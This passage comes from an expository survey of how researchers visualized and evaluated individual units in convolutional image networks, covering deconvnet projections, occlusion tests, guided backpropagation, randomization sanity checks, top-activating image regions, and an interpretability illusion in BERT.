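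The real calculation has the same form but many more numbers. In the ImageNet network, a fifth-layer filter covers 3 by 3 positions in each of the fourth layer's 384 feature maps, so one step turns a single activation into 3 × 3 × 384 = 3,456 values. The values that remain after rectification spread further in each layer, and the final picture fills at most the unit's receptive field of 139 by 139 pixels.

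Zeiler and Fergus rectified the values on the way down because the classifier's feature maps never contain negative values, and they thought a valid reconstruction shouldn't either. They also tried deleting the values at positions where the classifier's rectification had produced a zero, but found the pictures much less clear. They did not try to reverse the contrast normalization. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) that the procedure is close to computing a gradient. Springenberg and colleagues objected in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) that the switches tie each picture to one particular photograph.

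### What the projections looked like

Zeiler and Fergus made the published pictures from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 photographs that the network had not trained on. They drew a random subset of the feature maps in layers 2 to 5, found the nine strongest activations of each map, and projected each one separately. They printed the projections beside the patches of the photographs that had caused the activations.

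The random choice of maps is a strength because a random subset gives a better idea of what is typical. Le and colleagues had picked the best face unit out of a whole network, and we can learn little about the other units from it.

In the second layer, the maps responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer maps responded to textures and repeated patterns, such as mesh, and one responded to text. Fourth-layer maps varied more and were more specific to classes of object. One responded to dogs' faces and another to birds' legs. In the fifth layer, some maps responded to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs, in various poses.

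The projections varied less than the patches beside them. For the map that responded to dogs' faces, the patches contained fur, ears and background, but the eyes and noses stood out in the projections. Zeiler and Fergus took this as a sign of which parts of the patch most affected the unit's response.

Projections were especially useful for interpreting one fifth-layer map. Its nine patches seemed to have little in common, and someone who saw only the patches would probably have called the unit uninterpretable. The projections showed the grass in the background, with the foreground objects largely missing.

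The idea that this unit responds to grass is a hypothesis. Zeiler and Fergus didn't report covering the grass to see whether the activation fell, or measuring the response to empty lawns. The map also seems to conflict with a remark in an earlier version of the paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), that projections contain little background because the background is irrelevant to predicting the class. Grass is background in these photographs, but it may well help predict the class, since some animals and objects appear on grass far more often than others.

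Nine activations are also very few, since the validation set has an average of 50 photographs for each of the thousand categories. The projections clarify what the strongest responses have in common, but like any top-activating examples, they do not show the unit's precision or recall.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network's features were "far from random, uninterpretable patterns", and that with each layer they became more specific to classes and more tolerant of variation. They supported the first trend with numerical evidence by training a simple linear classifier on each layer's output to recognize the object categories in another dataset, Caltech-101. Its accuracy was 44.8% with the first layer's output, and rose to 66.2%, 72.3%, 76.6% and 86.2% with the second through fifth.

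In an experiment that appears in the earlier version of the paper, they tested the network's tolerance to image changes by shifting, enlarging and rotating five photographs. Small changes greatly altered the output of the first layer but had a much weaker effect on that of the seventh. The network's final answer was stable when they shifted or enlarged an image, but not when they rotated it.

Both measurements concern whole layers, however, so they are compatible with a distributed code.

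### Covering parts of the image

A projection is supposed to show which part of a photograph caused an activation. One way to check is to cover that part and see whether the activation falls. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at every position. Each time they recorded the total activation of one fifth-layer feature map, the probability the network gave the correct label, and the label it ranked first. They used the feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

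They published three examples, and Zeiler's thesis adds a fourth.

| Correct label | What the strongest map responded to | What the classifier's answer depended on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pomeranian | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| Car wheel | Text on the car | The wheel |
| Afghan hound | Faces | The dog |
| Ambulance | The front wheel | Many parts of the vehicle |

When the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, the map's activity dropped sharply. Zeiler and Fergus took this to validate the rest of their pictures too. It is good evidence of a kind that top-activating examples can't provide, because this test altered the image instead of just inspecting it. But it comes from a handful of photographs, and in each they tested only the map with the strongest response, where one would expect the clearest result.

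The test is also better at checking the pattern's location than its content. A square over a dog's face hides the eyes, nose, fur and outline of the head. If the activation falls, the unit must depend on something in that region, but not necessarily on the eyes and nose that are prominent in the projections.

The same experiment measured what the classifier depended on, and these results give less support to the idea that single units explain the network's answers. In the simple case, a picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". If a tennis ball in the picture remained visible, the network's first choice became "tennis ball".

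In the photograph with the Afghan hound, the strongest fifth-layer map responded to faces. Covering the faces reduced that map's activity, but the probability of "Afghan hound" fell when the square covered the dog. At some positions of the square, the top label changed to another breed, "mortarboard" or "academic gown". Zeiler and Fergus explained the mismatch by noting that the classifier uses many feature maps. Someone who looked only at the strongest map would have wrongly concluded that the network answered "Afghan hound" because of the faces. Of the four photographs, only one had a strongest map that responded to the thing the answer mainly depended on.

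Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged a general shortcoming, which is that each projection covers one activation and not the joint activity of a layer. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, addressed this by leaving out the step that sets the other activations to zero. They projected all of a layer's activations back together, so each picture showed what the whole layer had kept of the photograph.

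In a 16-layer network, the background gradually disappeared from layer to layer, while an eight-layer network kept more of it in its last convolutional layer. For a photograph that the deeper network labelled "mousetrap", the picture from the last layer mainly showed a mouse's head. Yu and colleagues suggested that this was because mice and mousetraps often appear together. Such pictures are better suited to explaining a network's answer, but they no longer give any information about individual units.

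### The same part in different dogs

The earlier version of the paper includes another experiment with covered images, which the published 2014 version leaves out. Some older recognition systems explicitly matched parts between images, such as the left eye in one face with the left eye in another. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network did something similar without any mechanism for it.

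They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part in each, for example the left eye. For photograph i they computed

εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ,

where xᵢ lists all the activations in a layer for the original image and x̃ᵢ lists them for the covered one. They kept only the signs of the differences, which record whether each activation went down or up. Then they compared every pair of dogs and counted how many signs disagreed. If covering the left eye lowers two activations and raises a third in one dog, but lowers one and raises two in another, one sign out of three disagrees and the score is 0.33. A low score means that covering the part has a consistent effect from dog to dog.

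| Layer | Random parts covered | Nose covered | Left eye covered | Right eye covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fifth | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.007 |
| Seventh | 0.073 ± 0.014 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |

In the fifth layer, covering an eye had a more consistent effect than covering random parts. The difference is less certain for the nose, because its range (0.079 ± 0.017) overlaps with the range for random parts (0.107 ± 0.017). Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the fifth layer establishes "some degree of correspondence" between parts.

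The position of the eyes in the image could explain at least some of this. The fifth layer's output still contains position, since each feature map is a grid laid over the image. Dogs that face the camera tend to have their eyes in similar places, so covering the left eye would change activations in the same cells of the grid each time, even if no unit responded to eyes in particular. The result for layer 7 fits this explanation, because that layer is fully connected and has no such grid, and its scores for eyes, nose and random parts are almost the same. Zeiler's thesis gives two reasons for the difference between the layers. The seventh layer loses position, and it also has to distinguish breeds of dog, so it may respond differently to each dog's eyes.

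A control could have distinguished between these explanations, for instance by covering the left eye in photographs where the dogs' heads are in different places. The five dogs give only ten pairs to compare. Like the measurements on whole layers, the score combines all the activations, so it can be low even if no single unit detects eyes.

### Using the pictures during training

Zeiler and Fergus also used the deconvnet to see how features developed during training. They saved the network after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 passes through the training images, and each time projected the strongest activation of randomly chosen feature maps. The lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper ones took 40 to 50 passes to develop, which is a practical reason to keep training after the lower layers have settled. Their full run of 70 passes took about 12 days on one graphics processor.

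A unit's picture sometimes changed abruptly between two stages because a different photograph now activated the unit most strongly. The unit itself needn't have changed much, since a slight adjustment of the weights can reverse the order of two photographs with nearly equal activations.

Pictures of the first-layer filters during training showed that a few had grown so strong that they dominated the rest. To prevent this, Zeiler and Fergus set a limit on the overall size of each convolutional filter's weights and scaled down any filter that exceeded it. They called this step crucial, though it didn't depend on the deconvnet, because first-layer filters can be displayed directly as images.

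### The change from 11-by-11 to 7-by-7 filters

Zeiler and Fergus's most consequential use of the pictures was to redesign their network. They had started with a copy of the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used to win the 2012 ImageNet competition. That network's first-layer filters are 11 by 11 pixels and move 4 pixels at a time (a stride of 4).

Zeiler and Fergus saw two faults in this network. Its first-layer filters responded mostly to very fine or very coarse patterns, with few in between. The projections from the second layer also contained aliasing artefacts, which are false patterns that arise when samples are too far apart. For example, a filter applied every 4 pixels gives the same series of readings for stripes that repeat every 5 pixels as for stripes that repeat every 20, so the layers above cannot distinguish them.

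In response, they reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The smaller stride gives a reading every 2 pixels, so stripes 5 pixels apart no longer look like broader ones. The new first-layer filters were more distinct and fewer were "dead", and the artefacts disappeared from the second-layer pictures.

The network also became more accurate. The usual measure is the top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five most probable labels. On the validation set it fell from 18.1% to 16.5%, a difference of about 800 of the 50,000 photographs, which is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of images. The top-1 error, which counts only the most probable label, fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

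This is better than most evidence that pictures of a network are informative, because the pictures led to a specific diagnosis and the remedy it suggested worked. If the artefacts had come from the deconvnet and not from the classifier, there would have been no particular reason for a smaller stride to help.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the two changes. The new network also had a stride of 2 in its second layer and full connections between the feature maps of its middle layers, where the original had left many out so that it could run on two graphics processors. Halving the first layer's stride in both directions also roughly quadruples the number of positions at which each filter is applied. This gives the next layers more input, which might well improve a network even if aliasing weren't a problem.

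Zeiler's thesis describes a network that did just as well while keeping the 11-by-11 filters and the stride of 4. It had more feature maps in layers 3, 4 and 5, with 512, 1,024 and 512 instead of 384, 384 and 256.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the 2012 network | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| 7-by-7 filters, stride 2 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| 11-by-11 filters, stride 4, wider middle layers | 38.3% | 16.4% |
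| 7-by-7 filters, stride 2, wider middle layers | 37.5% | 16.0% |

Widening the middle layers, a change that did not depend on the pictures, brought a gain of 1.7 points. The changes that the pictures had suggested brought 1.6 points, and both together brought 2.1, so either alone was enough for much of the gain. Some of the gain may come from the full connections in the middle layers, which all three improved networks share.

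The lower error rate is evidence that the deconvnet can reveal a flaw in an early layer, but hardly any evidence that it represents a unit in a late layer accurately. Zeiler and Fergus found the faults in layers 1 and 2, and they could have found the one in layer 1 without a deconvnet, by printing the filters. Projections revealed only the aliasing in layer 2. In the redesign, they did not use the pictures of dogs' faces and keyboards from layers 4 and 5, which did most to suggest that units detect objects.

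Success in competition still made the method's reputation. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, Clarifai, a team whose only listed member was Zeiler, had the lowest top-5 error in the 2013 classification contest, at 11.2%, or 11.7% without extra training data. Zeiler and Fergus also entered as a separate team and reached 13.5%. Both teams wrote that visualization with a deconvolutional network had helped them choose their architectures, but neither described a comparison with networks chosen another way. A team from the National University of Singapore came second with 13.0%, and Andrew Howard reached 13.6% mainly by training and testing on more variations of each image; neither mentioned looking inside a network.

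## How much of a deconvolution picture comes from the unit

A projection may look like a dog's face because the unit responds to dogs' faces, or just because the switches came from a picture of a dog. Several groups tried to separate the unit's influence from the photograph's, first by working out what the deconvnet computes, and then by changing the unit or the weights while keeping the photograph the same.

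### The gradient and the three rectifier rules

The gradient of an activation gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Programs compute it by backpropagation, which runs from the unit down to the pixels, as the deconvnet does. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman compared the two procedures one type of layer at a time.

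The deconvnet and the gradient computation are identical in a convolutional layer. If an input value rises by 1, each output computed from it rises by the weight connecting them, so the gradient passes back through the same weights that the deconvnet uses. They also agree in max pooling, where only the largest value in a block affects the output. The whole gradient therefore goes to that value's position, which is the position stored in the switch.

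They differ at the rectifier. Let x be the value that entered the rectifier on the way up, and r the value that arrives from the layer above on the way down. The gradient and the deconvnet apply the first two of these rules:

- Gradient: pass on r if x > 0, otherwise 0.
- Deconvnet: pass on r if r > 0, otherwise 0.
- Guided backpropagation: pass on r if both x > 0 and r > 0, otherwise 0.

Springenberg and colleagues, in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation as a combination of the other two. With four values, the rules give the following results:

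| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward input x | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal r | −1 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

At position 1, the pattern was present in the photograph but lowered the unit's activation. The gradient keeps this negative evidence, and the other two methods discard it. At position 2, the rectifier had output zero, so a slight change there would not have changed the unit's activation. The deconvnet still passes on a 4, the largest value in the row, so the projection can contain a pattern that the network did not detect there.

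In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) explain that the gradient's rule uses information from the photograph's forward pass, while the deconvnet's rule uses only the signal from the layers above.

The deconvnet produces recognizable outlines, while a picture of the gradient is usually noisy and smudged. But the gradient has an exact meaning, and it is harder to say what the deconvnet's outlines measure. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, point out that because the deconvnet discards negative values, no formula relates the brightness of its picture to the activation it is supposed to explain.

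### Networks without pooling

Springenberg and colleagues looked for a new rule because their 12-layer ImageNet network had no pooling layers. It shrank its feature maps by moving some filters more than one position at a time. Such a network has no switches, so the deconvnet takes only the starting activation from the photograph. The resulting picture depends only on the unit and the weights, as one would want from a picture of a unit.

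This method gave a clear pattern for each filter in the first three layers, but no sharp, recognizable structure in higher layers. *Striving for Simplicity* suggests that this is because a unit in a low layer responds to more or less one pattern, which a single picture can show, while a higher unit tolerates so much variation that no single image activates it most. A readable picture of a higher unit therefore requires a photograph to determine which of the possible patterns is shown.

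Samek and colleagues found the same dependence on pooling in a network trained on handwritten digits. When the network had no pooling layers, the deconvnet's picture for the answer "3" didn't adapt to a slight rotation of the 3 in the image.

Guided backpropagation works without switches because the condition x > 0 brings in information from the photograph. Springenberg and colleagues added 2-by-2 max pooling to their trained network to get switches for a comparison. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them, while the deconvnet failed completely without them and gave poorer pictures even with them. This may have been unfair to the deconvnet, since the network hadn't been trained with pooling, but guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures in another network that had. The pictures were judged by eye, and cleaner pictures are not necessarily more accurate.

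### The same photograph with a different unit

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) tested this most directly in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They put a photograph of a house through AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and recorded the switches and which rectifiers were active. They then used this same information to make three pictures, one starting from the most active unit, one from a randomly chosen unit, and one from a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer.

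These pictures barely differed from unit to unit, whether the researchers used the deconvnet, guided backpropagation (which they called DeSaliNet) or the gradient. They should have differed clearly if each one depicted its unit. The similarity was greatest in the final layer, where each unit represents a class, but it was also visible in the last pooling layer, which is about as deep as the fifth-layer units in Zeiler and Fergus's panels.

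This is less surprising given a rough count of the switches involved. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the receptive field of a fifth-layer unit covers 33 by 33 positions in each of the 96 pooled first-layer maps. That makes 104,544 switches, each pointing to one of nine places, whereas the unit is chosen from only 256 feature maps.

Switches store only positions, but these reveal a lot about an image. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare switches to the phases in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The phases determine where each wave's crests lie. If one keeps the phases but replaces the strengths of the waves with random numbers, the outlines in the image are still recognizable.

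They also trained networks to reconstruct photographs from another network's output and the stored information. The error was 36% lower with the switches than with the record of active rectifiers, and using both lowered it by a further 15%.

For units in the final layer, they checked whether the pictures at least singled out the main object. They took 4,276 photographs with known object outlines and used each picture as the starting point for an automatic cut-out of the object. They then measured the overlap, which is the area shared by the cut-out and the object divided by the total area the two cover.

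| Starting point for the cut-out | Average overlap with the object |
| --- | --- |
| The same blob for every photograph | 46.3% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.6% |
| Gradient | 57.1% |

The deconvnet was hardly better at finding the object than a blob that didn't depend on the photograph. Guided backpropagation and the gradient found the object, but their pictures changed little when a different unit was chosen. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore concluded that these pictures show whatever object the network has detected, not what a particular unit detects.

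However, their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the ones Zeiler and Fergus had published. They suspected that the difference came from Zeiler and Fergus's customized network, but they couldn't obtain a copy to check.

### Why the photograph reappears

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out mathematically how the photograph gets into a deconvolution picture. They began with a small network with one layer of random filters, a rectifier, and an output layer with random weights. This network has learned nothing, so if a recognizable cat appears in the picture, it must come from the photograph.

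The picture is a sum of weighted copies of the filters. Each patch of the photograph adds one copy of every filter, multiplied by the weight that connects the filter's response to the chosen output, except for the copies that the rectifier rule removes.

Suppose a patch has two pixels with values (1, 0), and there are four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two respond positively to the patch and the last two negatively.

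- Guided backpropagation keeps only filters that responded positively and have a positive weight. If all the weights are 1, the sum is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch itself with more contrast.
- The deconvnet, without pooling, ignores the responses. With the same weights, all four filters stay in and add up to (0, 0).
- The gradient keeps the two filters that responded, but also keeps negative weights. If their weights are 1 and −1, the sum is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch.

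With many random filters, all those that respond to a patch resemble it a little, and their other features cancel out on average. Guided backpropagation therefore approximately reproduces the photograph whichever output is selected, while the gradient and the deconvnet give noise.

With max pooling, the photograph starts to reappear in the deconvnet's picture. The largest value in a block is usually positive, so the switches act roughly like the condition x > 0. The match is imperfect because pooling skips some positive responses and must select a position even in a block that has none. Nie and colleagues think this mismatch may cause the texture-like artefacts in deconvnet pictures.

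Small filters also matter. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours has only 27 weights, and they estimate that recovering the image fairly accurately takes at most about a thousand such filters. When they connected each hidden unit to the whole image instead, 70,000 units gave a worse picture than 64 local filters.

They tested these predictions on VGG-16, a 16-layer network. With random weights, both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a cat in fine detail. With trained weights, the pictures lost some of the background, because trained filters don't respond to every patch. First-layer filters, for example, respond little to patches without edges. So the pictures contain information about what the network has learned, but much of it concerns which parts of the photograph the filters respond to.

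The chosen class had little influence on the pictures from the deconvnet and guided backpropagation. For each of 10,000 photographs, Nie and colleagues picked two classes at random and measured the pixel-by-pixel distance between the resulting pictures. The distance was much smaller for these two methods than for the gradient. In the trained network, it was slightly larger for the deconvnet than for guided backpropagation.

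Their explanation for trained networks is less rigorous than the one for random networks. They found that two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer had weights with nearly the same distribution, and inferred that all units in that layer would give nearly the same picture. But two units can have the same distribution of weights and still have their large weights in different places. The argument also doesn't directly apply to units in convolutional layers, where Zeiler and Fergus found dogs' faces and keyboards.

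### Randomizing a trained network

If a picture shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several methods this way, including guided backpropagation but not the deconvnet. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output down to the input, and compared the new picture with the original after each step. The gradient's picture changed, but the one from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however much of the network they randomized.

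They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten digit, the picture from guided backpropagation changed but still highlighted most of the digit, and someone who saw only that picture could easily have found it convincing. Guided backpropagation and its variants also gave the pictures most similar to those of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

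With some other methods, Adebayo and colleagues found that the signs of the values soon became unrelated to the original ones, but the outline of a bird remained visible. The same regions can stand out even when individual pixels have changed, which may explain why Mahendran and Vedaldi saw little difference between gradient pictures for different units while Nie and colleagues measured a large one.

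*When Explanations Lie* (2019) extends the randomization test to the deconvnet. The deconvnet failed, as did guided backpropagation and five other methods with altered backward rules. Of the methods with such rules, only DeepLIFT passed. The paper attributes the failures to information lost during the backward pass. Each backward step multiplies the signal by a matrix, and if these matrices contain no negative numbers, their product approaches a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting signal into the same picture, with only the brightness changed.

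For example, multiplying the signal (1, 0) three times by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives (2, 1), (5, 4) and then (14, 13). Doing the same to (0, 1) gives (1, 2), (4, 5) and then (13, 14). The two signals had nothing in common at the start and are now almost identical.

The deconvnet's filters contain negative weights, so this proof doesn't cover it directly. But in measurements on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 (another widely used image network), all the altered methods in the analysis except DeepLIFT showed the same convergence. The theory is still incomplete. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that existing accounts mostly explain one behaviour at a time, and looks for a common reason why these methods give readable pictures that are insensitive to the weights.

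Other researchers have disputed what the randomization tests prove. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the outcome depends on the images and the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the right object in the trained network and gave a visibly different picture in a random one.

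Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) add in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that we should expect similar pictures for different classes. A network that classifies photographs detects all the important features in an image, regardless of which class we ask about, and combines them into class scores only at the end.

They therefore used a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects. For questions about a single object, they measured how much of each picture's total intensity lay on that object. The average was 85% for the best method they tried, 58% for guided backpropagation, 49% for the gradient and only 18% for the deconvnet. Even when they counted every object in the scene, the deconvnet reached just 29%, so most of its picture lay on the empty background. Their reply is a good defence of guided backpropagation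 but not of the deconvnet.

The deconvnet did better in an earlier test by Samek and colleagues. They replaced small squares of a photograph with random pixels, starting where the deconvnet's picture was strongest, and recorded how quickly the score for the network's answer fell. On 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, the score fell faster than when they replaced squares in random order or in the order given by the gradient. So the deconvnet tends to mark regions that affect the answer. This is compatible with Mahendran and Vedaldi's result, since a picture that looked the same for every unit could still mark such regions.

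### When the unit selects the photographs

Many of these tests concern output classes, whereas Zeiler and Fergus's best-known pictures show units in convolutional layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment also compared different units on the same photograph, while each of Zeiler and Fergus's panels shows a single unit on the nine photographs that activate it most strongly.

Mahendran and Vedaldi acknowledge that a photograph selected because it strongly activates a unit already represents that unit before anyone applies the deconvnet. If all nine projections contain a dog's eyes and nose, we learn something about the unit, even if another unit would have given the same projections from the same photographs. But we learn it from which photographs were selected, so the patches printed beside the projections also show it.

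The projections were supposed to add to the patches by showing which part of each one the unit responds to, and the criticism is more serious here. Eyes and noses tend to have strong edges, so a method that partly recovers the photograph could make them stand out for many different units. The dog panel is therefore weak evidence that its unit responds more to eyes and noses than to fur.

The fifth-layer map that seemed to respond to grass is better evidence for the deconvnet. Its projections largely left out the foreground objects, which should have been prominent if the projections had only recovered the outlines in each photograph. The choice of unit therefore probably did affect these pictures. One could test this directly by keeping the nine patches and their switches and projecting a different feature map from the same position. If the grass still stood out, it would have come from the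 photographs rather than the unit.

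## Showing the image regions that excite a unit most

Much of what we learn about a unit from Zeiler and Fergus's panels comes from the choice of photographs, so one can print the photographs without the projections. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) did this on a much larger scale in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. They ranked about 10 million image regions by how strongly each activated a chosen unit, and printed the highest-ranked regions.

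### Maps of whole layers

At about the same time, two of these researchers were studying whether a network trained on ImageNet is useful for other tasks. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained their own copy of AlexNet, froze its weights, and used all the activations in one layer to describe an image. A linear classifier trained on the sixth layer's activations, with 30 photographs per category, reached 86.9% accuracy on Caltech-101. The best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features, reached 84.3%.

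They also visualized what the layers had learned, using an algorithm called t-SNE to place photographs with similar activations close together on a flat map. They coloured each photograph's point by its broad category. The categories were mixed up in the map of the first pooling layer but formed clear clusters in the map of the sixth layer. The sixth layer also separated indoor from outdoor scenes in a collection that the network had not been trained on.

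These maps are evidence that a layer's joint activity reflects categories, but they can't show whether any single unit does. The algorithm uses only the distances between the photographs' activations, so the map would look the same if the units were replaced with mixtures of units that preserve those distances.

### Ranking 10 million regions

Girshick and colleagues had built R-CNN, a system that finds and labels the objects in a photograph. An older program called selective search first proposes about 2,000 rectangular regions that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels, runs it through a version of AlexNet, and uses the activations to identify the object, if any, in the region. They tested it on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes, such as people, dogs and cars. R-CNN's mean average precision across the classes was 53.7% on the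 2010 edition, compared with 35.1% for an earlier system that used the same region proposals with hand-designed features.

To see what the network had learned, they examined the last pooling layer, which has 256 feature maps of 6 by 6 positions. They took a single position in one map as the unit. Because all 36 positions in a map share the same weights, there are only 256 different units to look at. The method treats one of them as if it were an object detector:

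1. Compute the unit's activation on all the region proposals from the test photographs, which the network has not trained on.
2. Sort the regions from the highest activation to the lowest.
3. Go down the list and delete any region that overlaps too much with a higher-ranked one in the same photograph.
4. Print the top 16, each with its activation and an outline of the unit's receptive field.

Without the third step, non-maximum suppression, regions showing a single dog could fill the whole display. The 10 million regions come from only 4,952 photographs, and selective search proposes many nearly identical rectangles around the same object. For example, if one square of 100 by 100 pixels lies 20 pixels to the right of another, they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover together, an overlap of 67%.

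Girshick and colleagues did not average the top regions into one picture, because that would have blurred together any different patterns that excited the same unit.

### Six units out of 256

The main display has six rows, each showing the top regions for one unit. Five rows each show one kind of content: people, text, red blobs, triangular structures with windows, or reflections on shiny surfaces. The remaining unit responded to both dogs' faces and arrays of dots.

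The unit that responds to dogs' faces and dot arrays looks like an early published example of what researchers now call a polysemantic unit, one that responds strongly to several unrelated things. But the faces and dot arrays may be related. A dog's eyes and nose are three dark spots on a lighter background, so the unit might respond to dark spots wherever they occur. It would then have a single visual meaning, though not one that matches an object. Covering the nose or showing the network three dots in the same arrangement could test this, but Girshick and colleagues reported no such test. Their caption mentions only the dot arrays and groups the unit with those that capture texture. Someone who ranked only photographs of animals would probably have called it a dog detector.

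The researchers picked the six units "to show a representative sample of what the network learns". A hand-picked sample can't be used to estimate how many units match an object, unlike Zeiler and Fergus's random selection. An appendix shows 24 regions for each of 20 more units.

Girshick and colleagues concluded that the network seems to combine "a small number of class-tuned features" with a distributed representation of shape, texture, colour and material. The next layer can then combine these features in many ways. This was a more cautious conclusion than the idea of one unit per object, and their detection scores give it some support. They measured R-CNN's mean average precision on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, using the output of different layers, before and after further training on the 20 classes:

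| Layer used for detection | Before further training | After further training | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last pooling layer | 44.2% | 47.3% | 3.1 points |
| First fully connected layer | 46.2% | 53.1% | 6.9 points |
| Second fully connected layer | 44.7% | 54.2% | 9.5 points |

The further training improved the pooling layer's score much less than the scores of the layers above it. Girshick and colleagues inferred that the pooling layer's features are general, and that most of the gain comes from learning to combine them for the new classes. This result fits a distributed code better than a set of dedicated class detectors, although a few such detectors could still exist.

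Shen and Xue (2014) soon drew a stronger conclusion from the same kind of display. In *Do More Drops in Pool5 Feature Maps for Better Object Detection*, they printed the top nine regions for six units and matched some of the units to buses, eyes, dot arrays and reflections. They reasoned that setting a feature map to zero would be like editing a concept out of the image. They therefore removed maps that didn't help classification, which they identified by how much each map's activity varied within and between classes.

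Detection was slightly better with the selected maps removed (59.8% mean average precision) than with randomly chosen maps removed (58.8%). But the selection was based on statistics alone, not on what any map responded to, so the one-point gain would be possible even if no map corresponded to a concept.

### Weaker responses and parts of a region

Sixteen regions out of 10 million are the top 0.00016%. Suppose a unit's activation is between 90 and 100 for 50 regions with dogs' faces, and between 70 and 80 for 5,000 regions with wheels. All of the top 16 would show dogs, but 99% of the regions with an activation of 70 or more would show wheels. Two remedies are to measure precision and recall over a whole class and to look at many more examples.

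In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) collected the 2% of ImageNet's validation images that most excited each unit in a version of AlexNet, giving 1,000 images or patches per unit instead of nine or 16. They clustered these by the activity of a whole layer, averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre, and used each average as the starting point for computing an optimal stimulus. This produced several pictures per unit, one for each kind of image that excited it.

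They also applied the method to the output units, using each class's training images. The unit for "grocery store" gave rows of fruit and vegetables from one starting point and the front of a shop from another. They concluded that units in every layer respond to several kinds of image, especially in higher layers. But the clustering algorithm always returns as many clusters as the user asks for, so we can't infer from the number of pictures how many kinds of image a unit responds to. Shop fronts and rows of fruit also belong to one concept, so a unit that responds to both could still be a good detector of grocery stores.

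The display also does little to solve the old problem of telling which part of an image matters. R-CNN's display outlines the receptive field in white, but the field is 195 pixels across in a region 227 pixels across, so the outline for a central unit encloses about 74% of the region's area.

### The same unit in different collections

Every unit has a top 16 in any collection of photographs, even one that lacks what the unit responds to most strongly. In that case, the list will show its next-best matches. The region proposals in R-CNN's display came from a benchmark with 20 labelled classes, while the network had first learned a thousand classes from ImageNet. Shen and Xue narrowed the choice further by cutting their patches only from areas that contained objects, so a patch of open sky could not appear even if a unit responded to it.

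The clearest demonstration of this problem comes from a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google network that converts a sentence into 768 activations in its last layer. They ranked sentences by how strongly they activated unit 221. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported a historical event, and those from a collection of novels described people taking an object out of a pocket or a bag. Each list alone would have seemed like convincing evidence of what the unit detects.

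The researchers then checked other units systematically. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a unit's top sentences or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from single units, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. So the patterns were real, but they depended on the collection. Across four collections, a unit had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random weighted combinations of units produced patterns about as often as single units did, in 27 of 33 sets.

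Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons:

- **The collections differ.** A simple classifier could tell from a sentence's activations which collection it came from. Each collection covers only a small part of the range of possible activations, so the extreme cases are different in each.
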